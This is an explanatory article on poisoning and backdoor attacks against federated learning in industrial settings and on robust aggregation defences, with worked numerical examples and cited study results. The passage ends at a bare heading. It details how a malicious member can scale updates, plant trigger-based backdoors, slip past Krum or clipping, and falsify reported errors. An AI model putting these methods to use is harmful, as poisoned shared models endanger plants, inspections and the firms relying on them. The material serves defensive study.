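# Attacks on jointly trained neural networks in industry, and the defences against them

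## How several companies train one model, and how a member can corrupt it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several parties hold and do not want to share. Each member of the federation (a company, a plant, or sometimes a single device) trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a server only the resulting change to the model, called the update. The server, or coordinator, combines the updates and sends the improved model back, and the cycle repeats. The model is usually a neural network, a function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes these numbers gradually until the outputs fit the examples.

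McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the term "federated learning" at Google, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had mobile phones in mind, which hold photographs and typed messages that would make good training data but that their owners would rather keep private. Companies soon saw a use for the method too. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists proposals from reinsurance, drug discovery and smart manufacturing.

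Because the coordinator never sees the data behind an update, it cannot directly tell whether honest training produced it. McMahan and colleagues mentioned members that send corrupted updates, but put the problem outside the scope of their paper. Other researchers took it up, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran fifteen published attacks against seventeen published defences in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge").

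### Why industrial firms train together

A steelworks needs pictures of cracks to train a model to recognise them, but a good steelworks produces few cracks. A water utility that wants to detect sabotage may never have recorded any. Rittig and Kortmann (2025), in *Federated Learning from Molecules to Processes*, make the same point about chemical plants, where records of anomalies are naturally scarce. Even the data from normal operation vary little, because plants run within narrow limits, partly for safety, so years of measurements may describe much the same operating point. Public data help only a little, because the usual benchmark for fault detection, the Tennessee Eastman process, is a synthetic record of one process.

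The firms are competitors and are reluctant to pool their records, although that would be the obvious remedy. The data were expensive to collect and reveal what a plant makes and how. Quan, Pathirana and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning for Cyber Physical Systems*, add that the machines in one industrial system may belong to several owners under different legal constraints, in which case nobody has the right to gather all the data in one place.

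Rittig and Kortmann tested federated learning on a simulated distillation column that separates methanol from propanol. Their model predicted how the column's state would develop over five hours when the feed composition and the liquid flow changed. Five imaginary companies ran the same column at different vapour flows. Four of them had 192 recorded runs each, and the fifth had two. Training alone, the fifth company got a mean squared error of $1.44 \times 10^{-3}$. With federated learning, its error fell to $1.33 \times 10^{-4}$, close to the $1.47 \times 10^{-4}$ it would have reached with 192 runs of its own.

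That is a tenfold improvement for a firm with almost no data, but the conditions are favourable because the five columns behave alike and everybody is honest. Rittig and Kortmann also cite a study of aluminium electrolysis, using process data from different producers, in which accuracy improved only slightly. How much a firm gains probably depends on how closely the other plants resemble its own.

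### One round of training

Avent and colleagues break a round into five steps.

1. The coordinator chooses the members that will take part.
2. It sends them the current parameters of the shared model, $w_t$.
3. Each chosen member $k$ trains on its own $n_k$ examples. It takes a small batch, computes the direction in which the parameters must move to lower the error on that batch (the gradient), takes a short step that way, and goes on to the next batch, often for several passes through the data. It ends with its own version of the parameters, $w_{t+1}^k$.
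4. The members send in their results and the coordinator combines them.
5. The coordinator installs the combination as the new shared model, $w_{t+1}$, and the next round starts from there.

The formula for step 4 is the aggregation rule. The standard one, which McMahan and colleagues introduced under the name Federated Averaging or FedAvg, is a weighted mean:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad n = \sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k .$$

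Here $K$ is the number of members in the round. If we write a member's update as $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$, the same rule reads

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k ,$$

so the shared model moves by the weighted mean of the updates. A plant with 30% of the examples has 30% of the influence. The coordinator cannot count examples that it cannot see, however, so it must either believe each member's figure for $n_k$ or weight everyone equally, as Zhang and colleagues do in their tests. A member that overstates its data under the original rule gains influence without touching the update at all.

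Every round begins by sending all members the same parameters, because averaging networks that started from different parameters can produce a bad one. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks to read handwritten digits, each on different examples. The average of the two networks performed badly when they had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, it did better on the full training set than either network alone.

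Even then, the averaged model can perform so badly in the early rounds that a coordinator might well suspect sabotage when there is none. In a second experiment by Rittig and Kortmann, four simulated companies trained a model to predict a property of chemical mixtures. After one round, their separate models had errors between 0.123 and 0.146, while the averaged model had an error of 2.770. Thirty rounds later, the averaged model's error had fallen to 0.050, and it outperformed all of the separate models.

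### A few companies or very many devices

The literature distinguishes "cross-silo" federations, whose members are organisations, from "cross-device" federations, whose members are phones or other devices, and the difference matters a great deal for security. Avent and colleagues put the typical number of organisations in a cross-silo federation at 2 to 100, and *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) gives much the same upper limit. The coordinator knows each company by name, nearly all of them are always available, and most take part in every round. A cross-device federation may draw on a million to ten billion devices. It samples about 50 to 5,000 of them per round and will probably use each device at most once while training a model.

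Industry uses both company federations, such as five steelworks that share a defect detector, and device federations, such as a hundred thousand pumps at customers' sites whose readings a manufacturer uses for training. A single malicious member has far more influence in a small company federation than in a large device federation. One malicious company among ten supplies a tenth of the average in every round, and can see what its last update did before it composes the next. If a device federation has a million members and draws 1,000 at random each round, one malicious device takes part about once in 1,000 rounds, and then supplies a thousandth of the average. The malicious share, the fraction of members that the attacker controls, therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind of federation it refers to. In a federation of ten companies, it is either zero or at least 10%.

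Companies currently handle this risk mostly by trusting each other. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people who build, use or study company federations, largely in healthcare and finance. All of them described projects that rest on established relationships and legal contracts, and every deployed system had one trusted party as coordinator. A contract lets the other members retaliate against a cheat, but as Kuo and colleagues note, it adds no defence against the attack itself. It also assumes that the cheat signed it. An intruder who has broken into a member's network is not bound by the contract, and that member may not know that its updates are malicious. The interviews did not cover factories, where practice may differ.

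### What an attacker wants, controls and knows

In untargeted poisoning, the crudest form of attack, the attacker tries to make the shared model perform badly on everything or to keep its training from converging. Targeted poisoning causes one chosen error and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour intact, so a detector might still find scratches and dents but miss one particular type of crack. A backdoor is a targeted attack that makes the model err when the input carries a mark chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. In an example that Avent and colleagues use, the attacker adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and labels them as birds, and the finished model then classifies any green car with that mark as a bird. They also use the word "backdoor" for an attack that makes the model classify all green cars as birds, but it is clearer to reserve the word for attacks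 with a trigger, since the trigger lets the attacker decide when the error happens. The usual measure of a targeted attack or a backdoor is the attack success rate, the share of the chosen inputs on which the model makes the error the attacker wanted.

A member may also try to infer another member's data from what the federation sends it, without corrupting the model. A member that does this can follow the protocol exactly, so checking for unusual updates would not catch it.

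Attacks differ mainly in whether the attacker controls the data or the update. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data and lets the member's own software compute the update as usual. This requires access to the cameras, the sensors or the people who label the pictures, but not to the training software. The simplest form is label flipping, in which the attacker changes labels from "crack" to "sound" and leaves the pictures alone. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update itself before the member sends it, and can send any numbers. Model poisoning is at least as powerful as data poisoning, because the attacker can directly send any update that corrupted data would produce. Avent and colleagues conjectured that it is strictly more powerful, but knew of no formal proof.

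The attacker may also control several members and have them act together, or change tactics from round to round. An attacker who takes over the coordinator can do almost anything to the model.

Every member of a federation receives the parameters of the shared model each round. Attacks differ in what else they require, and Zhang and colleagues classify them partly on this basis. An attacker who reverses the sign of an honest update and enlarges it needs no information about other members. The "A Little Is Enough" attack requires the mean and spread of the honest updates for each parameter, so that the attacker can choose malicious values just inside the spread. The "Fang attack", named after its first author, also uses the aggregation rule, and an attacker who does not know the rule guesses one. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to pass it.

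Some of these requirements are easier to meet in a small federation, even though members do not normally see each other's updates. A member that knows the weights used in the averaging can subtract its own contribution from the published average, which leaves the combined update of the others. If there are only two members, this gives it the other company's exact update.

A malicious update is harder to detect when the members' data are uneven, because honest updates then disagree with each other. Data are uneven when their distribution differs from member to member; the papers call this "non-IID", for "not independent and identically distributed". In McMahan and colleagues' formal definition, the average error on one member's data, as a function of the parameters, may be an arbitrarily bad guide to the average error on everyone's data. Rittig and Kortmann list causes in chemical plants,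 including different raw materials, different operating conditions and sensors of different type and quality. Using public pictures of digits and everyday objects, Zhang and colleagues found that the defences they tested worked less well against model poisoning when the data were uneven. Rittig and Kortmann judged in 2025 that studies of attacks on federated training were still lacking for industrial processes.

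### Ten members, one of them malicious

Suppose that ten members have equal weight and that the model has a single parameter. Honest training says that the parameter should go up by 1. Nine members send $+1$ and the tenth sends $-19$:

$$\frac{9 \times (+1) + (-19)}{10} = \frac{-10}{10} = -1 .$$

The shared model moves as far in the wrong direction as it should have moved in the right one, even though nine of the ten members sent updates in the right direction. The attacker can produce any other mean $m$ by sending $10m - 9$, and FedAvg does not limit the size of that number. One published attack, model replacement, does this with a whole network. The attacker trains a version with a backdoor and multiplies the update by roughly the number of members, so that it survives the averaging.

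Such an attack is powerful and also conspicuous. Among nine values of $+1$, a $-19$ is hard to miss. A coordinator that took the median in place of the mean would get $+1$ and lose nothing, and rules in this spirit go by the name of robust aggregation. (The coordinator does have to see the separate values. Under secure aggregation, a form of cryptography that reveals only the sum of the updates, it would see $-10$ and have no idea who was responsible.)

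The model might also have a second parameter, which governs how strongly it reacts to a chalk mark on a steel sheet. The honest members have no chalked sheets in their data, so they send $+1$ for the first parameter and $0$ for the second. The attacker adds some pictures of chalked, cracked sheets, labelled "sound", to the tenth member's training data and changes nothing else. That member's software trains as the protocol prescribes and sends $+1$ and $+0.5$, so the mean across all ten members is $+1$ and $+0.05$. Training on the ordinary task proceeds normally, while the reaction to chalk grows by 1 over twenty rounds. The honest members' updates don't reverse this growth, because the second parameter doesn't matter for their data.

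Real networks do not divide up their parameters this neatly, and honest training can gradually erase a backdoor. But some attacks use the same idea. Neurotoxin, for example, places its changes in parameters that honest members rarely update. When data are uneven, the $+0.5$ does not identify the attacker, because an honest plant with a new camera or an unusual steel grade would also send values that nobody else sends. That plant might be the member whose data the federation needs most.

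Zhang and colleagues' measurements support this for images. With no attack, accuracy on handwritten digits averaged 95.1% across their defences and settings. Sign reversal, a conspicuous form of model poisoning, lowered it to 57.9%. A backdoor planted through the training data left accuracy at 94.2%, but the trigger worked 73.3% of the time. On small colour photographs, the same backdoor lowered accuracy only from 71.2% to 69.7% and worked 74.2% of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore nearly useless as a warning sign of a backdoor. These results do not show that a well-chosen defence would fail, because they average over good and bad defences, including the plain mean.

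Corrupting only the data can also fail, because the attacker gives up the freedom to send whatever numbers would work best. Flipping labels without a trigger succeeded on 26.6% of the chosen digits and only 9.1% of the chosen photographs.

### What an error costs in a factory

The companies train together because faults are rare, but that rarity also makes accuracy a poor measure of harm. If 20 steel sheets in 10,000 have cracks, a model that passes every sheet is right 99.8% of the time but useless for inspection. If an attacker makes the model miss only one kind of crack, the drop in accuracy is too small to notice. The harm appears later, after a customer has used a cracked sheet in something that has to bear a load.

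In maintenance, a model estimates how many hours of service remain in an engine or a bearing, and the operator plans repairs around that estimate. If the estimate is too low, the operator throws away good parts and stops the machine more often than necessary. If it is too high, the repair comes late, perhaps after the part has failed and damaged whatever was attached to it.

The third case is an anomaly detector that fails to raise an alarm. Many plants use, or would like to use, such a detector, which is a model that learns the plant's normal behaviour and raises an alarm at departures from it. Operators notice when a detector fails across the board, because it goes off all day, and they switch it off and go back to watching the gauges. But they have no reason to switch off one that fails only in the situation an attacker has prepared, and a pump can then run dry or a tank overfill while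 the control room screen shows nothing unusual.

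## Robust averaging tested on production-line and aircraft-engine data

A coordinator that cannot inspect the members' data can still compare their updates with one another. Most defences start from that comparison and assume that honest members are the majority and send roughly similar updates. *AUROR* (Shen, Tople and Saxena, 2016) presented an early defence of this kind for collaborative deep learning, its term for an arrangement very close to federated learning. In this arrangement, the members add some random noise to their gradients before sending them.

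### Auror, a filter for mislabelled data

Shen and colleagues began with a data-poisoning attack. They split 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits among thirty members, 2,000 each. A malicious member kept only the pictures of one digit, such as 7, copied them until it had 2,000, and labelled them all as another digit. With three malicious members, the finished model mistook the first digit for the second 65% of the time, averaged over all pairs of digits. With nine, it did so 96% of the time, and accuracy over all digits fell by 24 percentage points from the 86% measured without an attack. On German traffic signs, nine malicious members made the model mistake 79% of bicycle-crossing signs for wild-animal-crossing signs.

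Mislabelled data shift some parameters much more than others, and Auror looks for those parameters.

1. During the first ten passes of training, the coordinator takes each parameter separately and sorts the members' gradient values for it into two groups, using a standard clustering algorithm (k-means).
2. If the centres of the two groups lie further apart than a threshold, the parameter counts as "indicative".
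3. For each indicative parameter, the members in the smaller group become suspects.
4. A member that is a suspect for more than half of the indicative parameters counts as malicious. The coordinator drops it and trains the model again without it.

When the attackers relabelled 7s as 8s, Auror found 64 indicative parameters, all in the network's last layer. Two honest members were among the suspects for three of the 64, far fewer than half. Auror caught every malicious member when 10% to 30% of members were malicious. After retraining, the attack success rate was below 5%, and accuracy was at most 3 points lower than without an attack.

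An attacker can try to avoid detection by mislabelling fewer pictures. When six of the thirty members were malicious and each mislabelled only 14% of its pictures, Auror caught none of them, and the model misread 34% of the targeted digits. Shen and colleagues count this as a success for the defence, because the attacker had to give up most of the attack's effect to hide. A steelworks whose detector missed a third of one kind of crack would probably not call the defence a success.

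The threshold is also a weakness. Shen and colleagues set it at 0.02 for the digits and 0.0045 for the traffic signs, so the coordinator needs to know roughly how far honest gradients differ before it can flag a member as suspicious. That was easy to estimate here because all thirty members drew their pictures from the same pool. The attackers also corrupted only their data, whereas an attacker who writes the update directly can pick each value to stay inside the threshold.

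### Seven rules and what they assume

Most later rules change the averaging so that a minority of strange updates has little effect, without identifying the culprit. Researchers call a member that may send anything "Byzantine". *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) collects the main rules and the assumptions behind their proofs. In the formulas below, $K$ members, $M$ of them malicious, send updates $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_K$. The first test is the ten-member example, in which nine members send $+1$, the tenth sends $-19$, and the plain mean is $-1$.

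The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter $i$ separately and keeps the middle value:

$$\Delta^{(i)} = \operatorname{median}\{\Delta_1^{(i)}, \dots, \Delta_K^{(i)}\}.$$

The median of ten values is the midpoint of the fifth and sixth when sorted, which are both $+1$ in the example. The proof assumes that honest gradients have bounded variance and that, for each parameter, their distribution is not too lopsided. The second condition matters because training needs the mean, and the median of a lopsided distribution can lie far from it.

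The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter. It discards the largest and the smallest values, a fraction $\beta$ at each end, and averages the set $U_i$ of those that remain:

$$\Delta^{(i)} = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)K} \sum_{x \in U_i} x .$$

With $\beta = 10\%$, the trimmed mean drops the $-19$ and one of the $+1$s, and the other eight values average $+1$. The coordinator has to set $\beta$ at least as high as the share of malicious members. If two of the ten members sent $-19$ and $\beta$ stayed at 10%, one $-19$ would remain among seven $+1$s, and the result would be $-1.5$, which is worse than the plain mean with one attacker. The proof also assumes that all the moments of the gradients are bounded, which is a stronger assumption than the one for the median and rules out very rare but very large honest values.

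Krum selects one member's whole update and discards the rest. It gives each update a score, the sum of its squared distances to its $K-M-2$ nearest neighbours, and the lowest score wins:

$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2 ,$$

where $N_i$ is the set of those neighbours. With $K=10$ and $M=1$ there are seven of them. An honest member in the example has eight others at distance zero, so it scores 0. The attacker scores $7 \times 20^2 = 2800$, and Krum returns $+1$. The coordinator must guess $M$ in advance. The proof of convergence requires $c\,\sigma < \lVert g \rVert$, where $\sigma$ measures the spread of the updates, $g$ is their expected value and $c$ depends on the number of malicious members and of parameters. Put plainly, honest members have to agree with each other quite closely compared with the distance the model still has to move. The condition gets harder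 to meet late in training, when $g$ shrinks.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates,

$$z = \arg\min_{z} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert z - \Delta_k \rVert .$$

No formula gives this point directly, so the coordinator approximates it with Weiszfeld's algorithm, which starts from a guess and averages the updates, weighting each by one over its distance from the guess. The average becomes the next guess. In the example, starting from the plain mean of $-1$ gives 0.76, then 0.97, then 0.997. The experiments in *FedSECA* (2024) also stopped after three steps. According to *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Machine Learning via Over-the-Air Computation* (2021), training under this rule converges to a neighbourhood of the best solution if fewer than half of the members are malicious. Here too, the proof that Li and colleagues cite assumes that the spread is small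 relative to the expected update.

Norm clipping limits how long an update may be and leaves its direction alone:

$$\Delta_k \leftarrow \Delta_k \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\right).$$

With $\tau = 1$, clipping shrinks the $-19$ to $-1$ and the mean becomes $+0.8$. This works only if short updates do little harm, but a patient attacker can do harm with short updates over many rounds. In the earlier chalk example, the poisoned update of $+1$ and $+0.5$ has a length of 1.12, so clipping at 1 barely shortens it. The reaction to chalk then grows by about 0.045 per round instead of 0.05.

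FLTrust requires some data of the coordinator's own. The coordinator trains on a small trusted dataset, which yields a reference update $\Delta_0$, and gives each member a trust score according to the angle between the member's update and the reference: $T_k = \max(0, \cos(\Delta_k, \Delta_0))$. It then rescales every update to the length of the reference and takes the weighted mean

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_j T_j} \sum_{k=1}^{K} T_k\, \frac{\lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\, \Delta_k .$$

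The value $-19$ points in the opposite direction to a reference of $+1$, so it scores zero and drops out. Li and colleagues note that rules using trusted data can in principle cope with a malicious majority, which none of the rules above can do. But the coordinator often has no such data, and in industry the trusted set would have to resemble the data from all the members' machines, including the unusual ones.

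FoolsGold works against an attacker who controls several members, or invents some, and makes them all pull the same way. It adds up each member's updates over all the rounds so far into a total $H_k$ and lowers the weight of any member whose total resembles somebody else's. Leaving out some corrections, the weight is

$$v_k = 1 - \max_{j \neq k} \cos(H_k, H_j).$$

FoolsGold reverses Krum's assumption and assumes that honest members differ from each other while attackers are alike. It fails completely in the ten-member example, because the nine honest members are identical and get weight zero, while the attacker resembles nobody and alone determines the result. The example is unfair to FoolsGold because it has only one parameter, whereas real updates have thousands in which to differ. Still, FoolsGold was not designed for a single malicious company acting alone, which is likely in a federation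 of ten companies.

### AutoGM and the Bosch data

The geometric median starts with equal weights for all members. Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Aggregation in Federated Learning Empowered Industrial IoT*, proposed a version for industry that adjusts the weights as it goes, the auto-weighted geometric median or AutoGM. It minimises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k \lVert z - \Delta_k \rVert + \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert \alpha \rVert^2 , \qquad \alpha_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k \alpha_k = 1,$$

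over the result $z$ and the weights $\alpha$ together. The coordinator alternates between the two. It holds the weights fixed and finds the weighted geometric median $z$. Then it holds $z$ fixed and recomputes the weights. If $d_k$ is the distance of member $k$ from $z$, the best weights are

$$\alpha_k = \max\!\left(0, \frac{\eta - d_k}{\lambda}\right),$$

with $\eta$ chosen so that they add up to 1. Members close to $z$ get more weight, and members further away than $\eta$ get none. The setting $\lambda$ decides how strict this is. A very large $\lambda$ gives nearly equal weights, which brings back the ordinary geometric median, and a small one leaves only the members nearest to $z$.

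In the ten-member example, $z$ is $+1$ and the attacker is at a distance of 20, so it loses all its weight if $\lambda$ is 180 or less. Suppose instead that the tenth member is an honest plant with odd equipment that sends $+3$. Its distance is 2, and it loses all its weight only if $\lambda$ is 18 or less. A setting between 18 and 180 would therefore exclude the attacker but not the honest plant, but only because the attacker's value is so far from $z$. An attacker who sends $-1$ is also at a distance of 2, so no setting of $\lambda$ would exclude it without also excluding the honest plant.

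The documentation for the *Byzantine-Robust Aggregation* code lists two test datasets. One is a two-class set of factory data from Bosch, hosted on the competition website Kaggle. The documentation describes these data as images, probably by mistake, since the well-known Bosch dataset on Kaggle is a table of measurements taken from parts on a production line, with a label for the parts that failed inspection. The other dataset is FEMNIST, which contains handwritten characters from 3,500 users. The documentation does not specify the attacks or the shares of malicious participants, and it gives no error rates, so it does not show how well AutoGM protected the Bosch classifier.

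The experimental study by the same three researchers gives detailed figures for AutoGM under attack, though for digits and small colour photographs. They simulated 20 members, five of them malicious, all taking part in every round. The attackers tried random noise, sign flipping, label flipping, "A Little Is Enough" and inner product manipulation. When the photographs were evenly distributed and each member took 50 training steps per round, AutoGM worked as intended against the conspicuous attacks. Noise and sign flipping each reduced the plain mean to 10% accuracy, the level expected from random guessing among ten classes, while AutoGM kept 71% under both. Without an attack, AutoGM reached 73%, 7 points below the mean's 80%.

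Inner product manipulation reverses that picture. Each malicious member sends the average honest update multiplied by $-\epsilon$, which gives a mean of

$$\frac{K - M(1+\epsilon)}{K} \times (\text{average honest update}).$$

With $\epsilon = 100$ the factor is about $-24$ and the plain mean collapses. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ the factor is $12.5/20$, or 0.625, so the mean still moves in the right direction, but more slowly. It reached 76%, compared with 55% for Krum and 45% for AutoGM, so the coordinator would have done better against this attack without a defence. The five malicious updates are identical and fairly close to the honest ones, so a rule that favours a tight cluster can select them and push the model backwards. One malicious member out of twenty was enough to lower the results of Krum, the geometric median and AutoGM by about 10 points each.

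### Honest plants that look like attackers

Most of the rules above measure how unusual an update is, but an honest plant's update can be unusual for good reasons.

Suppose nine of ten honest steelworks have similar cameras and send values from 0.80 to 1.20 in steps of 0.05. The tenth has just installed a new camera whose pictures look different, and its honest training produces a value of $+3$. The plain mean is 1.2, while the median and the trimmed mean with $\beta = 10\%$ are both 1.025. Both would still be 1.025 if the tenth plant had sent 300, so the size of its correction has no effect. Under Krum, with $M=1$, the plant in the middle of the cluster scores 0.11 and the plant with the new camera scores 26.7, about 240 times as much. Krum will never select the tenth plant, and an attacker who sent $+3$ in its place would get the same score.

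Rare faults make the problem worse, because a majority rule is badly suited to passing on what only a few plants have learned. Suppose that the tenth plant honestly sends the same two numbers as the chalk attacker, $+1$ and $+0.5$, because it alone has learned to react to a mark found on one grade of steel. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all return $+1$ and $0$, which blocks the attacker but also discards what the honest plant has learned. No formula that uses only one round of updates can tell the two cases apart, since its input is identical in both. Even if four of the ten plants had met the fault, the other six would still send $0$, so the median would remain $0$.

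In their experimental study, Li and colleagues measured how much this reduces accuracy by distributing the same photographs very unevenly, so that some members had no pictures of some classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent with 50 training steps per round. "Small manipulation" is inner product manipulation with $\epsilon = 0.5$. In the last two columns, five of the twenty members are malicious.

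| Rule | Even data, no attack | Uneven data, no attack | Uneven data, sign flipping | Uneven data, small manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 80.2 | 63.4 | 10.0 | 56.9 |
| Median | 80.7 | 57.6 | 48.6 | 20.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.8 | 63.0 | 48.0 | 30.9 |
| Krum | 72.0 | 27.1 | 23.3 | 10.0 |
| Geometric median | 72.9 | 28.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| AutoGM | 73.1 | 30.1 | 26.2 | 10.0 |
| ClippedClustering | 79.7 | 62.5 | 24.3 | 53.3 |

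With uneven data and no attacker, Krum, the geometric median and AutoGM reached less than half the accuracy of the plain mean. The gap was larger when members sent a single gradient per round instead of training for 50 steps first. The mean then reached 81%, while Krum, the coordinate-wise median and AutoGM each reached 10%. Li and colleagues suspect that distance-based rules produce a result close to one member's update, which represents the other members poorly when everyone's data differ.

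One strange result supports this. The "A Little Is Enough" attack raised Krum's accuracy on unevenly distributed photographs from 27% to 47%, and AutoGM's from 30% to 49%. Presumably Krum often selected a malicious update, which this attack keeps close to the honest average, and this improved the model more than a single member's honest update would have.

The trimmed mean performs best among the older rules, since it loses almost nothing when nobody attacks and holds 48% under sign flipping. *Defense strategies in federated learning against adversarial attacks* (2026) also found it the most robust of the defences it tested, which included Krum. It is not a safe choice, however, because the small manipulation reduced it to 31%, well below the plain mean.

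ClippedClustering is the study's own proposal. The coordinator first clips every update to the median length of all updates so far, a threshold that a malicious minority cannot control. It then splits the members into two groups according to the angles between their updates and averages the larger group. On even data this withstood most of the attacks. Li and colleagues then designed an adaptive attack against it, in which the malicious members know the rule and all the honest updates. They send updates that are just similar enough to the larger group to get in and otherwise point as far away from the right direction as possible. On uneven data, training failed to settle once more than about 15% of the members were malicious. (In one such run with digits, the model still named 92% of them correctly although its error measure had run off the scale, because accuracy counts only the top answer.)

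The split in these tests is extreme, with members lacking whole classes of pictures. Ten steelworks that roll similar sheet would probably differ less, but how much less is hard to say without factory data. Li continued the work in his doctoral thesis. According to Uppsala University's *Doctoral thesis defence* (2025), the thesis includes Blades, an open-source benchmark for testing how uneven data and other conditions affect robust rules.

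### Six airlines with one engine each

A coordinator can test how well each member's model predicts instead of judging updates by their distance from the others. Landau, de Pater and colleagues (2025) did this for aircraft engines in *Federated learning framework for collaborative remaining useful life prognostics*. They argued that rules such as Krum and the median assume similar data at every member, which airlines with different routes do not have.

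The model estimates remaining useful life, the number of flights an engine has left before it fails. Airlines replace engines well before they fail, so each airline has very few records that run to failure. The study used N-CMAPSS, a public set of simulated turbofan records, and gave six imaginary airlines one engine each, with 63 to 89 flights until failure. The inputs were 13 sensor readings, such as fuel flow and turbine temperature, and four operating conditions, such as altitude, all averaged over 20 seconds. The final test used three other engines that belonged to no airline.

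The European aviation regulator requires airlines to validate such a model before they use it, which normally means testing it on a common set of data. Landau and colleagues instead kept the test data at the airlines. Each airline sets aside 20% of its flights for testing and trains on the other 80%. After every round, the coordinator sends the new shared model to all six airlines. Each tests it on its own reserved flights and reports only the sum of its squared errors. The coordinator adds the six sums and, at the end, keeps the version with the lowest total. In the main run, this was the version after round 61 of 100.

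With plain FedAvg, the shared model had a root-mean-square error of 9.9 flights on the three test engines. A model trained on pooled data reached 6.3. Airlines that trained alone did much worse on average, at 15.8 flights, but they varied widely:

| Training | Error on the test engines (flights) |
|---|---|
| Pooled data | 6.3 |
| Federated, FedAvg | 9.9 |
| Airline A alone | 22.1 |
| Airline B alone | 12.4 |
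| Airline C alone | 19.3 |
| Airline D alone | 8.6 |
| Airline E alone | 17.3 |
| Airline F alone | 15.2 |

Airline D would have done better training alone, because its engine happened to wear out in much the same way as the test engines. Landau and colleagues point out that an airline cannot know beforehand whether this will happen.

For robust aggregation, they had the airlines test each other's models before the coordinator combines them. Under "full" validation, every airline tests all six models, and a model's score $E_j$ is the median of the six errors. Under "random" validation, one airline chosen by lot tests each model. The coordinator can then adopt the model with the lowest error outright ("best"), or take a weighted mean ("softmax"). For the weighted mean it inverts each error, $A_j = 1/E_j$, standardises the results to $Z_j = (A_j - \mu)/\sigma$, with $\mu$ and $\sigma$ the mean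 and standard deviation of the six, and sets

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{Z_j}}{\sum_i e^{Z_i}} .$$

Landau and colleagues illustrate the weighting with two airlines whose errors are 20 and 25, which receive weights of 0.80 and 0.20. But with two airlines the standardisation always produces these weights, even for errors of 20 and 20.1, because it preserves only which error is smaller. With six airlines, the weights also depend on the relative sizes of the gaps between errors, but tiny gaps still give the same weights as large ones in the same proportions.

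The researchers then added random noise to the sensor readings of airlines B and E, with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 1 times the sensor's own. The errors over all three test engines, measured in flights, were as follows.

| Aggregation | No noise | Noise 0.1 | Noise 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 9.9 | 10.2 | 12.3 |
| Random, softmax | 11.2 | 12.0 | 10.5 |
| Full, softmax | 10.1 | 12.9 | 10.1 |
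| Random, best | 12.2 | 10.4 | 13.4 |
| Full, best | 11.6 | 11.7 | 9.5 |

FedAvg was best with little or no noise, and the softmax rules overtook it once the noise multiplier reached about 0.7. Some of the differences are probably due to chance. Full validation with the best model did better under heavy noise (9.5) than with clean data (11.6), though noise surely does not help. Landau and colleagues warn that slightly different starting parameters can change which model wins a round. With only three test engines, a gap of one or two flights is weak evidence of a real difference.

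The record of which airline's model won is more informative about honest outliers. Under random validation with slight noise, airline E, whose sensors were noisy, won 17 of the 50 rounds listed in the study, while airline F, whose data were clean, won one. At the higher noise level, E still won eight rounds and F won seven. A test on other members' data therefore favours models that suit those members' engines, not just those trained on clean data, so an honest airline with an unusual engine can lose, much as it would under Krum.

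### Bad sensors are not attackers

All six airlines in this study are honest. The noise is random, with no particular direction, and nobody tailors it to the averaging rule. The results are therefore some evidence of how the method handles faulty sensors, but very little evidence of how it handles deliberate attack. The formulas appear open to several kinds of attack.

The softmax weight is never zero. If five airlines do equally well and the sixth sends a useless model, the sixth still gets about 1.7% of the weight. That is harmless when its parameters are merely poor. But the rule does not limit their size, so a malicious airline can send parameters a million times too large, which will wreck the shared model even at 1.7% weight. Norm clipping would prevent this, but the study did not combine it with softmax weighting.

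Adopting the best model outright stops such a crude attack but creates a different vulnerability. Under the "best" rule, the winning model in a round has all the influence, whereas FedAvg would give it roughly a sixth. A model with a backdoor can predict normally on every reserved flight, because none of those flights contains the trigger. If it wins the round, it replaces the shared model completely, so the attacker does not have to enlarge the update to survive averaging. With random validation, an accomplice who happens to draw the attacker's model can also report an error of zero for it.

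An airline could also manipulate the choice of the final version. The coordinator adds up the errors that the airlines report for the shared model, and one false number can distort a sum just as it can distort a mean. An airline could report an enormous error after every round except the one it prefers, and the coordinator would keep the version from that round. A median would be harder to manipulate, but it would also ignore an airline if the model really did work badly for its engines.

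Mutual testing also protects privacy less well than FedAvg, because competitors receive each airline's own model rather than only the combined one. Landau and colleagues acknowledge that a model can reveal facts about its training data.

Some research has examined deliberate attacks on maintenance models. *Secure PDM* (2025) combines a filter for malicious updates with rewards for honest participation, and reports that it detects and mitigates attacks on two maintenance datasets, AI4I 2020 and a NASA collection of acoustic and vibration data. The filter uses principal component analysis to find the main directions in which the updates vary, and flags updates that do not fit. Some other industrial methods are tested on the usual image datasets. *CRACAU*, for example, is a robust training method for factory networks and has a proof of convergence, and its tests used handwritten digits and the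 same small photographs on which AutoGM failed when the data were uneven.

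## Poisoned training images in steel-surface inspection

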